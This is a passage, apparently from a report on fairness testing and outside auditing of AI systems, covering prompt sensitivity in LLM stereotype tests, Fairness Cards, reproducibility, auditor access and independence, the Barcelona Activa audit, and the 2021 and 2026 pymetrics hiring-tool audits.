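| Job applicant | **6.5%** | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 1 |
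| Story | 21.0% | **23.0%** | 18.5% | 13.5% | 4 |
| Workplace incident | 4.0% | **13.0%** | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2 |
| Personnel memo | 0.5% | **4.0%** | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0 |

The worst result in each family is in bold. A tester who used only stories would have flagged every group, while one who used only memos would have flagged none. Christian men had the worst result in the job-applicant prompts, and Muslim men had the worst in the others.

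Each percentage comes from 200 responses, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The worst job-applicant result is 13 flagged responses and the worst memo result is 8, a difference too small to show that the two families lead to different verdicts. The difference between stories and memos, 46 flagged responses against 8, is much too large to be due to chance.

Still, the stories may not contain more stereotypes. They were about 30 per cent longer than the other responses, which gave the model more chances to use a flagged word, and a flagged word such as "quiet" might describe an office rather than a person. The researchers chose a word list because outsiders can check exactly how it works, but they acknowledge that it misses implied stereotypes. Having people or another model grade the responses might have produced different results.

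Sampling settings also affected the results. For stories about Muslim men, the flagged share rose from 17 per cent at the lower temperature to 29 per cent at the higher one. In a separate run with fixed prompts, changing only the seed moved the worst group's rate between 9.4 and 12.5 per cent. The design implies 32 responses per group for each seed, so this is the difference between three flagged responses and four. The seed didn't change the verdict, since every result was above the 5 per cent threshold, but with so few responses it easily could have if the rate had been closer to that threshold.

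### Refusals and the served system

Testers also have to decide how to treat a model's refusals. Suppose a tester sends 200 requests about each of two groups. The model answers every request about the first group and uses a stereotype in 10 answers, or 5 per cent. It refuses 80 requests about the second group and uses a stereotype in 9 of the other 120. If the tester counts refusals as harmless answers, the second group's rate is 4.5 per cent, slightly lower than the first group's. If the tester excludes them, it is 7.5 per cent. Neither figure shows that the model refused 40 per cent of requests about one group and none about the other, which may be the more serious unfairness.

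Vladimirova and colleagues kept refusals in their Qwen results and reported them separately, finding at most one in 800 responses for any group. But they tested only the base model, with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant," so the result is weak evidence about a served system, which is the model as users encounter it, with any added instructions and filters. A developer whose claim covers a chatbot built on Qwen has to test the chatbot itself, and repeat the test after changing a filter.

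### The Fairness Card

Vladimirova and colleagues propose that developers record these choices on a Fairness Card whenever they claim that a generative system is fair. The card has eight fields, and the researchers filled in a shorter version for their own test.

| Field | What to record | Entry for the Qwen test |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system | Version, training date, where people use it, and how the served system differs from the base model | Version downloaded in March 2026, with no added filters |
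| Intended use | Users, high-risk uses and uses to avoid | Showing how prompts affect results, not hiring or lending |
| Fairness scope | Which harms the test covers, and who defined them | Stereotypes, demeaning words and refusals |
| Protected groups | Which traits and combinations, and how the tester identified them | Sex combined with religion, both stated in the prompt |
| Evaluation protocol | Prompts, rewordings, seeds, sampling settings and treatment of refusals | 320 prompts, five seeds and two settings, with refusals counted |
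| Metrics and decision rules | Scoring method, pass mark and reasons for it | Word lists, with an alarm if any group exceeds 5% in any prompt family |
| Mitigations and trade-offs | Steps taken to reduce bias, and their side effects | None |
| Monitoring | How the developer will track changes after release | None |

The four prompt families give different results, but the decision rule flags a model if any group exceeds 5 per cent in any family. Qwen therefore fails, and a developer could not avoid that verdict by publishing only the memo results.

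The last two fields are blank because the researchers allow a lighter card for academic papers. They expect commercial developers to complete both, although their example card for an invented chatbot has no section for either. They also recommend confidence intervals, but the results on the Qwen card don't include any.

The researchers acknowledge that developers could still choose prompts that make their systems look fair, and that a card cannot settle which groups and harms matter. A card also doesn't measure harm from decisions about jobs or loans. If a company keeps changing its system without telling anyone, an outsider may not be able to repeat the test, even with a complete card.

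The researchers argue that without comparable tests, nobody can tell whether better training data or regulation has reduced bias or just shifted it, for example from stereotypes to refusals. This is their reply to critics who would put the effort into those measures instead. Fairness also won't necessarily improve as companies make models safer, though some expect it to. A model can become safer on average while getting worse for one group, for example if a stricter filter refuses that group's requests more often.

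Another view is that each community should set its own standards, because people disagree about what is fair. The researchers answer that those communities would still need comparable evidence about how a system behaves. They accept that wording and settings affect every test of a language model, but they think the problem is worse for fairness tests because a small shift can turn "no difference between groups" into "a difference" while average performance barely changes.

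The argument for Fairness Cards is less convincing on the objection that companies will treat the card as a box to tick. The reply is that the card standardises what developers disclose and leaves them free to define fairness. That is true, but it doesn't show that developers will fill it in honestly. Like model cards, Fairness Cards will probably need outside pressure.

The researchers say their proposal would be less urgent if large studies found that verdicts stayed the same across prompts and settings. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that verdicts change.

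### What to release

Published code and data often don't work for anyone else. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) looked at 85 papers that used language models. Eighteen used OpenAI's models and came with code and data that looked complete. The researchers could run only five of them, and did not fully reproduce the results of any.

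To let a stranger repeat a fairness test, a developer should release:

- the claim and the rule for passing, with proof of the date on which the developer wrote them down
- the exact version of the model, the dates of the test, and any instructions, filters or later processing in the served system
- the test items or records with their group labels, or the name of a third party that holds them
- a list of which records went into the training and test data, since a seed may produce a different split in newer software
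- the code that prepared the data, including how it handled missing values and small groups
- every prompt in full, including the format and order of the answer options
- the temperature and other sampling settings, the length limit, the seeds and the number of responses per prompt
- the definition of a refusal, the number of refusals for each group, and the results with and without them
- the scoring code or instructions to human raters, and the version and prompt of any model that graded the responses
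- the software versions, type of chip and numerical precision
- every response before scoring, with the date and time
- the counts and confidence interval for each group, the results of each run, and a list of the other analyses the developer tried

*BiAxisBias* (2026) uses one table to give some of the details needed to repeat its test: the seed, the number of runs and the purpose of each analysis. The researchers also kept the models' responses fixed so that others can re-analyse them.

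Someone outside the team should try the whole package on a different computer before the developer publishes it. That person will probably notice a missing file or an unexplained setting that the team overlooked.

### When a commercial model changes or disappears

A complete package can still become unusable if the company withdraws the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific language models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42 per cent of cases, the company had withdrawn the model before the paper came out or was due to withdraw it within two years. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its retirement for 11 December 2026. These were medical papers, but the same retirement dates apply to fairness tests of these models.

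Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Testers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version instead of the latest one. OpenAI says it won't change such versions in ways that affect their output, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how reliably OpenAI keeps this promise.

To detect a change, a tester can send the same prompts every month and compare the results with the normal variation between runs. This takes a lot of prompts. If the share of stereotyped responses rose from 4 to 7 per cent, a tester with 200 independent responses a month could not rule out chance, while one with 2,000 could.

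Once a model is no longer available, outsiders can still use the saved responses to check the arithmetic, count refusals differently or try another scoring method. They cannot test the model on new prompts or confirm that the responses came from it. They can run the test on the model's successor, but the result will apply only to the successor. If the new result differs from the old one, the reason could be the new model or an unnoticed change in the test.

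A tester can prepare for this by also running every test on a model that anyone can download and keeping a copy of that model. If the copy later gives the same results, the procedure probably hasn't changed, and any difference in the commercial model's results more likely comes from the commercial model.

It matters that the tester keeps the copy. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight model variants tested became unavailable a month after the measurements. One was Gemma 3 12B. Another team could still run it because Google lets anyone download it, but perhaps not with the settings the original service used.

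If nobody outside the company can download a model, the company could keep old versions running for testers or leave a copy with a third party. If it does neither, buyers should ask for a new test when the company replaces the model.

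## Giving outside auditors access to a deployed system

Outside auditors can't use a published test package without access to the deployed system. How much they can learn depends on how much access the company gives them, from its published documents alone to a full copy of the model. The table uses a hiring tool as an example.

| Access | A claim the auditor can test | A claim the auditor cannot test |
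|---|---|---|
| Public documents | "Our published results are within our five-point tolerance" | "Our published results are correct" |
| Black-box queries: sending inputs and seeing outputs, without seeing the model or its data | "Changing an applicant's name does not change the score" | "Women and men who applied last year passed at similar rates" |
| Logs of real decisions, with outcomes | "Women and men who applied last year passed at similar rates" | "The recruiters caused the gap, not the software" |
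| Training data and code | "We could not have built an equally accurate tool with a smaller gap" | "The finished tool has no gap" |
| Model weights: the numbers the model learned in training | "The model's probabilities do not favour either group, even when its final answers match" | "Recruiters follow the tool's advice equally often for both groups" |

### What each level can test

An auditor can use public documents to check the company's arithmetic, look for missing groups and see what the tool predicts, but still has to trust the company's figures.

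Auditors who can query a system can produce new evidence about it. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examined 15 US lawsuits, complaints and regulatory actions. In one, the EEOC alleged that iTutor's recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An auditor could look for such a rule by submitting the same application with different birth dates. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only query access for Gender Shades, because they supplied their own labelled photos.

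Invented applications don't show who really applies. Suppose a tool passes only people with five years of unbroken employment. Pairs of applications that differ only in the name will get identical results. But if 60 per cent of male applicants and 45 per cent of female applicants meet the rule, women pass at 0.75 times the men's rate. Cen and Alur point out that auditors who know the mix of applicants can estimate selection rates from queries alone.

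An auditor can use a system's logs to see who applied and what the system did. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the face recognition system at Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, once produced over 900 alerts in five days for one stored image. If the logs also include outcomes, such as who repaid a loan, the auditor can calculate error rates.

Logs can also clear a company of suspected discrimination. New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card after customers complained that its lending algorithm discriminated against women. The bank identified the reasons for each disputed decision, such as the applicant's debts or missed payments. The regulator also analyzed the lending policy statistically and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination.

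Regulators and plaintiffs can demand records through subpoenas and court proceedings, but Chien and colleagues report that companies often supply incomplete or inconsistent information, sometimes because they kept poor records and sometimes on purpose. Other outsiders depend on rules that require companies to publish data. US mortgage lenders must report their lending data. Applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union for racial discrimination cited a regulator's research based on this data.

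Auditors can use training data and code to see how developers built a model. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking software gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which spread emotional posts more widely. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have forced the company to justify the weighting.

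Training data and code can also help plaintiffs in US discrimination cases. If a practice harms one group, the company can defend it by showing that its business needs it, but the defence fails if the plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. An auditor with the data and code can build alternative models and compare them, although Chien and colleagues say that efficient ways to search for them don't yet exist. Data and code alone cannot show how the finished model treats people, because models trained on the same records can give different predictions for the same person, as Cooper and colleagues found with COMPAS.

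Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. They compare having the model's weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every part. An auditor with the weights can run tests in private and see how close the model came to giving a different answer. But the weights do not include the product's filters or any record of what people did with the model's output.

### The health-risk tool that predicted cost

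Jacobs and Wallach's example of a poor proxy, the tool that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, comes from a 2019 *Science* study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the tool as "competently predicting the wrong thing". Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

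A simplified example shows why queries alone would have missed this. A hospital offers extra care to anyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000 a year. It spends an average of $2,500 per chronic illness on white patients and $2,000 on Black patients, so a white patient qualifies with four illnesses but a Black patient needs five.

An auditor might invent pairs of patients with the same medical bills but different races. Both patients in each pair would get the same score, so the tool would look fair. Logs of scores and later costs would not reveal the problem either, because the cost predictions would be accurate for both groups. The auditor would need medical records to compare how ill the patients were. Sending real records to the tool as queries could also work, but an auditor who has those records already has the outcome data.

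Auditors should therefore ask for data on an outcome that reflects the tool's purpose, which may differ from the outcome it predicts. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to identify who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why any proxy is a good measure of the real goal. Otherwise, they warn, an audit can give a political choice the authority of a technical result. A company could answer these questions in a public document. A reader who learned from it that a care programme selected patients by cost might well suspect harm, but would still need health data to measure it.

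### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access, which lets them query the model, because queries test the model itself, while training data, code and design documents describe how a company made it. Stephen Casper and colleagues responded to the common reliance on queries in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. According to *Applied and Filtered*, they argue that auditors also need to see inside the model and to learn about its development, its deployment and the organisation using it. The health-risk tool supports their case, since the evidence of harm was in medical records.

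The arguments for limiting auditors' access concern trade secrets, privacy and the work involved. The more an auditor receives, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the product, and a leak could help a competitor or an attacker. Under California's privacy law, the required risk assessments do not oblige a business to reveal trade secrets. Training data may also contain personal information. Auditing a model's internal workings takes expert time, and the audit may need redesigning when the developer changes the model. An auditor who tests the model through queries can send the same ones to the next version.

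Cen and Alur add that software is easier to test this way than people. A recruiter who knows about an audit can hide a preference, but software will give its usual answers. This is true only if the auditor tests the same system that everyone else uses, and Cen and Alur list how to guarantee that as an open problem. A company that recognises an auditor's questions could also prepare for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot designed to prevent this. Google DeepMind staff say that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts in the pilot.

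Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions and may not show how to fix a problem, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. The level of access should depend on the claim. A vendor that says names don't affect its scores can let auditors test this with queries, but one that claims equal error rates should also provide data on actual outcomes.

Trade secrets justify controlling auditors' access but seldom justify refusing it. A company can share material under a confidentiality agreement, as the hiring-test vendor pymetrics did with its auditors, or use cryptography to prove a result without revealing the model.

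### The audit of Barcelona's employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* is an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, by the auditing firm Eticas. Employers send vacancies to the agency, whose analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and draw up shortlists. The auditors obtained about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The records included sex, age, origin, education, salary band and how far the candidate progressed.

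The auditors did not get TalentClue's matching rules or any fairness tests its vendor had run. Barcelona Activa didn't have them either. The records also lacked candidates' skills and experience, and 24 per cent had no information on gender.

The audit covered seven stages: receiving the vacancy, assigning an analyst, choosing keywords, searching the platform, receiving the results, drawing up the shortlist, and the employer's final choice. The auditors identified risks at every stage but could not measure them all. Nobody had recorded which keywords the analysts used, which candidates the search left out, or why the analysts rejected people.

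Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison is uncertain because the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions. Shortlisting rates varied much more by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
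| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The agency also matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than men, by an average of €1,147, and the minimums were lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of Barcelona's workforce but did not appear in the records. They may not have registered, or someone may have removed them from the data.

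Some of the other findings are weaker. The agency shortlisted 3.5 per cent of the 285 non-binary candidates, compared with 11.9 per cent of men, and forwarded none of them to employers. The shortlisting gap is too large to be chance if the 285 records are independent. The lack of forwarded candidates could be chance, because the agency forwarded only about one in 200 Spanish candidates, and at that rate there is roughly a one-in-four chance that it would forward none of 285. The results by origin appear inconsistent, because the paper reports that 0.077 per cent of 242 candidates from outside the EU reached an employer, but one person would be 0.4 per cent. One candidate can also appear in many records, so the significance tests probably overstate the certainty of all these results.

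The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18 to 9 per cent, which alone would narrow the gap in points. But that drop doesn't explain the whole improvement. If there were about as many women as men, women's shortlisting rate went from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9 times men's.

The audit could not determine whether the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates caused the gaps. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded how often they did. Black-box access to TalentClue might have helped, because the auditors could have run the same searches on matched profiles and seen whom the platform returned. A public agency could require such access, and a record of every search, as a condition of buying the software.

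### Who pays, who can veto and who has legal protection

Even with excellent access, an auditor may be unable to report freely. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says claims about AI safety still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. An assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid upsetting the client.

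Public funding avoids that pressure but can bring other limits. An EU research grant supported the Barcelona audit and restricted it to bias and fairness, so the auditors did not assess the privacy and governance risks they had noticed. The paper's author recommends continuous monitoring, which independent providers could support. That may be good advice, but the author works for Eticas, an auditing firm that could profit from it. The paper discloses the grant and its restriction, but not whether Barcelona Activa could have blocked publication.

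The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations, sets out rules for evaluators working inside the largest AI companies. Under these rules, a company should not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them or make their pay depend on the findings. The evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose what access they had. The signatories also ask companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

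These rules would also suit fairness audits. They allow a fixed fee, which may be the only way to fund some audits. The contract could let the company correct factual errors and ask the auditor to remove trade secrets by a set date, but not let it change the conclusions or delay the report indefinitely.

Auditors who work without a company's permission keep control of their findings but risk losing access. Some create fake users to see how a platform treats them, which may break its terms of use. Duo, a security news site, describes an open letter warning that independent evaluators fear legal action and account suspension without appeal. The letter asks companies to promise a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith research that follows established disclosure practices, and a technical safe harbour, which would stop companies closing researchers' accounts. Researchers who look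 for security flaws in ordinary software already have more of this protection.

A company's voluntary promise may not protect a researcher from others involved. If a vendor allowed outsiders to test its hiring software, an employer using the software could still object to receiving made-up job applications, so an auditor would need permission from both.

### What auditors should disclose

Readers need to know about these arrangements to judge an audit. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes six features that auditors should disclose, along with their assumptions, limitations and reasons for their choices. The researchers checked 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025. They scored each feature 0 if a report left it out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for full information.

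| Feature | What to disclose | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system and purpose of the test, and when the results will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What the auditors could see, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How someone chose the auditors and who paid them | 0.15 |
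| Review | Who checked the work, and how to request corrections | 1.10 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about how the auditors were chosen or paid. The three that gave this information were all from developers. No report by an outside tester, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the non-profit METR, scored above zero for integrity.

The scores measure disclosure, so a well-run evaluation could score badly, and a report that stated it had no outside review could get full marks for review. The reports mostly concern the abilities and safety of general-purpose models, and fairness audits may differ. But the missing details would take only a few sentences, and a confidential audit could still include them with sensitive parts removed.

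Even with disclosure, a narrow audit can miss important harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that CDT is also concerned that companies might gain too much influence over their assessors, and that the industry's proposals may miss civil rights violations because they mostly concern catastrophic risks. For example, an evaluator with full access to a model but a contract covering only cyberattacks would have no reason to check how the model ranks job applicants.

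CDT's conditions for effective assessment cover what is assessed and whom the assessment serves, as well as access. Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". For a fairness audit, the access agreement could state which groups and harms the auditor will examine, who must respond to the findings and by when, and whether the auditor can return to test the correction.

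## A hiring tool audited twice: pymetrics in 2021 and 2026

Few hiring tools have had even one thorough outside audit, but two teams of researchers have examined the one sold by pymetrics. The first team studied its code in 2020 and reported in 2021 that the tool passed. The second studied its recommendations for real applicants and reported in 2026 that, for many jobs, they had an adverse impact on Black and Asian people.

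### How the tool scored applicants

Applicants to an employer that used pymetrics played 12 or 16 short online games based on psychological experiments. The software measured how people played, so nobody could win or lose. In one game, players popped balloons, which was meant to show how willing they were to take risks.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how pymetrics then built a model for each job from three sets of players:

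- 50 to 100 of the employer's current staff who did the job well
- a comparison group from pymetrics' database, chosen to resemble likely applicants
- usually more than 10,000 other players who had stated their race and sex, with each group equally represented

The model learned to distinguish the successful staff from the comparison group. pymetrics used the third set only to check whether the model passed different groups at similar rates. Applicants who played more like the successful staff got higher scores. The tool typically labelled those above the 70th percentile "highly recommended", those between the 50th and 70th "recommended", and the rest "not recommended". An average position attracted about 2,400 applications, so an employer was unlikely to look at people in the lowest band.

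In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) claimed that it removed bias from every algorithm in advance to comply with US employment rules, and that it frequently checked deployed models on real applicants. Its internal documentation was more exact, requiring every model to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 by race and by sex, at both the 50th and 70th percentiles, before release. Unlike most hiring vendors' claims, this requirement specifies the groups, the measure and the threshold.

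### The 2021 audit

Wilson and colleagues called their work a cooperative audit because pymetrics agreed to it and gave them privileged access. pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to Northeastern University and paid the full amount before the auditors delivered their findings. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson published the contract, the budget and an agreement that he would not work for a competitor. pymetrics could review drafts and had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly, but the auditors had the final say over the text.

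Pymetrics agreed on the audit's scope with the auditors in advance but did not know which tests they would run. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. According to the paper, these four contributed to the background and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results.

The auditors received pymetrics' internal manuals, source code and the working files for seven completed models. The company had picked five of the models at random from the previous six months, and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. Only the seventh came with the data used to train and test it. The auditors also watched a pymetrics data scientist build and release a model, to confirm that the company used the code they had studied.

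| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Did the code calculate impact ratios correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Did the models use race or sex to score people? | No, only the bias test used them |
| Could an employer get a biased model through by supplying manipulated staff data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Could a careless or dishonest data scientist release a biased model? | The software would not have prevented it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a colleague's review made it unlikely |
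| Could the method of filling in missing game data distort the bias test? | Some groups had more missing data than others, but other methods gave similar impact ratios |

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics passed, but their audit had limits. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They did not check whether the games predicted job performance or audit the company's annual checks on deployed models. Their verdict did not cover models customised for particular clients.

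They also could not confirm that the players in the bias test resembled a particular job's applicants. A model can pass a bias test on one set of people and fail it on another. Suppose a model passes 70 per cent of fast players and 40 per cent of slow ones, whatever their race. If half of each racial group in the bias test plays fast, 55 per cent of each group passes and the impact ratio is 1. But if 60 per cent of a job's white applicants and 20 per cent of its Black applicants play fast, the pass rates are 58 and 46 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.79.

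The auditors considered the company's later checks a reasonable safeguard against this problem, since pymetrics told them it replaced any model that failed. The summary of their report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, was less carefully worded, stating that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". The audit supports that statement for the bias test but contains no results for real applicants.

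### Results for real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues obtained those results for the 2026 study. Their data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. They counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics did when it published results.

No racial group had an impact ratio below 0.8 when all the positions were pooled. Compared with white applicants, the ratio was 0.90 for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants. The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race.

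| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% |
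| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% |

The correction accounts for the number of tests. If the tool had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group in each flagged position, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

The flagged positions, about a tenth of those tested, received a quarter of Black people's applications because they tended to be large. This is partly because the test can detect smaller gaps when there are more applicants. If a position had 500 white applicants, 58 per cent of whom were recommended, and 30 Black applicants, the impact ratio would have to fall below about 0.69 for the gap to be statistically significant. Some positions that passed may therefore have been too small to judge. The study could not test most of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants.

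These percentages are easy to misquote. In a public summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers wrote that 26 per cent of Black applicants had applied to positions that discriminated against them, but 26 per cent is the share of their applications that went to such positions. The share of applicants was 30.7 per cent for Black applicants and 18.5 per cent for Asian applicants.

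The study also covered the combinations of race and sex that the 2021 audit had left out. Black women sent 43.8 per cent of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35.4 per cent. These figures are partly a result of splitting applicants into more groups, which tends to raise the highest selection rate and so lower the other groups' impact ratios.

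### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each of two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants | Impact ratio for white applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 600 (0.6) | 400 (0.4) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
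| Finance job | 400 (0.4) | 600 (0.6) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 (0.5) | 1,000 (0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of the two jobs' ratios | | | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Each job has a large gap, but the pooled figures show none. A Black applicant for the finance job gets no benefit from the advantage Black applicants have in the warehouse job.

The last row helps to explain why the study's tables give Black applicants an "aggregate impact ratio" of 0.839, although the pooled rates of 52.5 and 58.3 per cent give 0.90. The caption describes 0.839 as an average across positions. Apparently, the researchers divided each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group in each position, then averaged the ratios. White applicants score 0.962 on this measure because they were not the most selected group in every position. With pooled rates, their ratio would be 1.

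Unlike in the example of two opposite gaps, most of the effect at pymetrics was probably dilution, in which many positions with small gaps hid a few with large ones. After correction, only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, compared with 82 against Black applicants. However, in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana describes cancelling gaps as roughly the pattern they found.

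Dilution alone could produce the study's pooled figures. Suppose ten jobs have equal numbers of applicants from each group, and the tool recommends 58.3 per cent of white applicants for every job. If it recommends 54 per cent of Black applicants for nine jobs and 39 per cent for the tenth, the pooled rates are 52.5 per cent for Black applicants and 58.3 per cent for white applicants, as in the study. The tenth job has an impact ratio of 0.67, and Black applicants do not have the higher rate for any job.

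### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the false alarms that come with hundreds of separate tests. The correction uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal.

The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one its own limit. With m tests, the limit for the smallest is 0.05 × 1/m, for the next 0.05 × 2/m, and so on up to 0.05. The tester then finds the last p-value within its limit and counts that result and every one before it as significant.

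For example, five jobs might have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.300. Without correction, the first four are significant because they are below 0.05. The corrected limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first three remain significant.

The method is designed to limit false alarms, meaning flagged positions where the true rates are equal, to about 5 per cent of the significant results. That is roughly four of the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. A position with a true ratio of 0.85 could still be flagged if its measured ratio fell below 0.8, because the correction is not meant to prevent that kind of error.

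A stricter method, the Bonferroni correction, would require every p-value to be below 0.05/772, or about 0.00006. It limits the chance of even one false alarm, but it would miss more real gaps. An auditor looking for positions to investigate further can usually tolerate a few false alarms.

### What made the 2026 study possible

pymetrics had stored each applicant's game results, scores and recommendations under an ID that linked the same person's applications to different employers. Its records also included applicants' answers to an optional question about race. The position-by-position test needed little more than this.

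The models also gave the same score whenever they received the same game results, unlike a chatbot, whose answers can vary, so the researchers could test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models, but because of changes to the company's systems, only 939 got results. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models. Among people who actually applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected by all ten. The researchers had to rely on pymetrics to run the models correctly, but the race results did not depend on this experiment.

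The data-use agreement protected the researchers' right to publish. pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft and could demand the removal of confidential information, but it could not change or block the findings. It could also delay publication by up to 30 more days to file a patent. However, either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the university would have had to stop using the data, so pymetrics could have stopped the work before it produced any results.

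### What limits the findings

The agreement prohibits sharing the data, so other researchers cannot reanalyse it. Bommasani and colleagues have published their code, which lets outsiders check the method but not the numbers. Even the original team may be unable to answer a new objection, because its access ended on 31 December 2025 and the agreement required it to delete the data within 24 hours.

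About 60 per cent of the race data is missing because some applicants chose not to answer and some employers did not let pymetrics ask. The researchers expect they underestimated the total adverse impact, because they could not test positions with too few answers. That is reasonable for the number of affected positions, but the percentage could be higher or lower than 10.6.

The data are also old. They end in December 2022, four months after Harver, another hiring-software company, bought pymetrics. The study's results are therefore weak evidence about the tool Harver sells now.

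Many of the positions may have been outside the United States, and the four-fifths rule has no legal force there. Bana raises this as a weakness of earlier research, but it applies to her own study too, since London was the most common city in the data. It affects what the results mean legally more than it affects the test of pymetrics' claim, because the claim covered all of the company's models.

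Bommasani and colleagues had no data on whom employers hired or how well those people worked, so they cannot say whether a fairer model would have chosen staff equally well. They also have no direct evidence of what caused the gaps. Bana guesses that some ways of playing the games are more common in certain racial groups, and that training a model on an employer's existing staff may widen the gaps if those staff are not diverse.

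### Whether the two audits conflict

The two audits mostly address different questions. Wilson and colleagues examined whether pymetrics tested its models properly before release, while Bommasani and colleagues examined how the models treated applicants. Raghavan and Kim draw a similar distinction between developers, who use statistical tests as a target when designing a model, and courts, which use them to judge the effects a practice has already had. A model that meets the developer's target can still produce unequal results.

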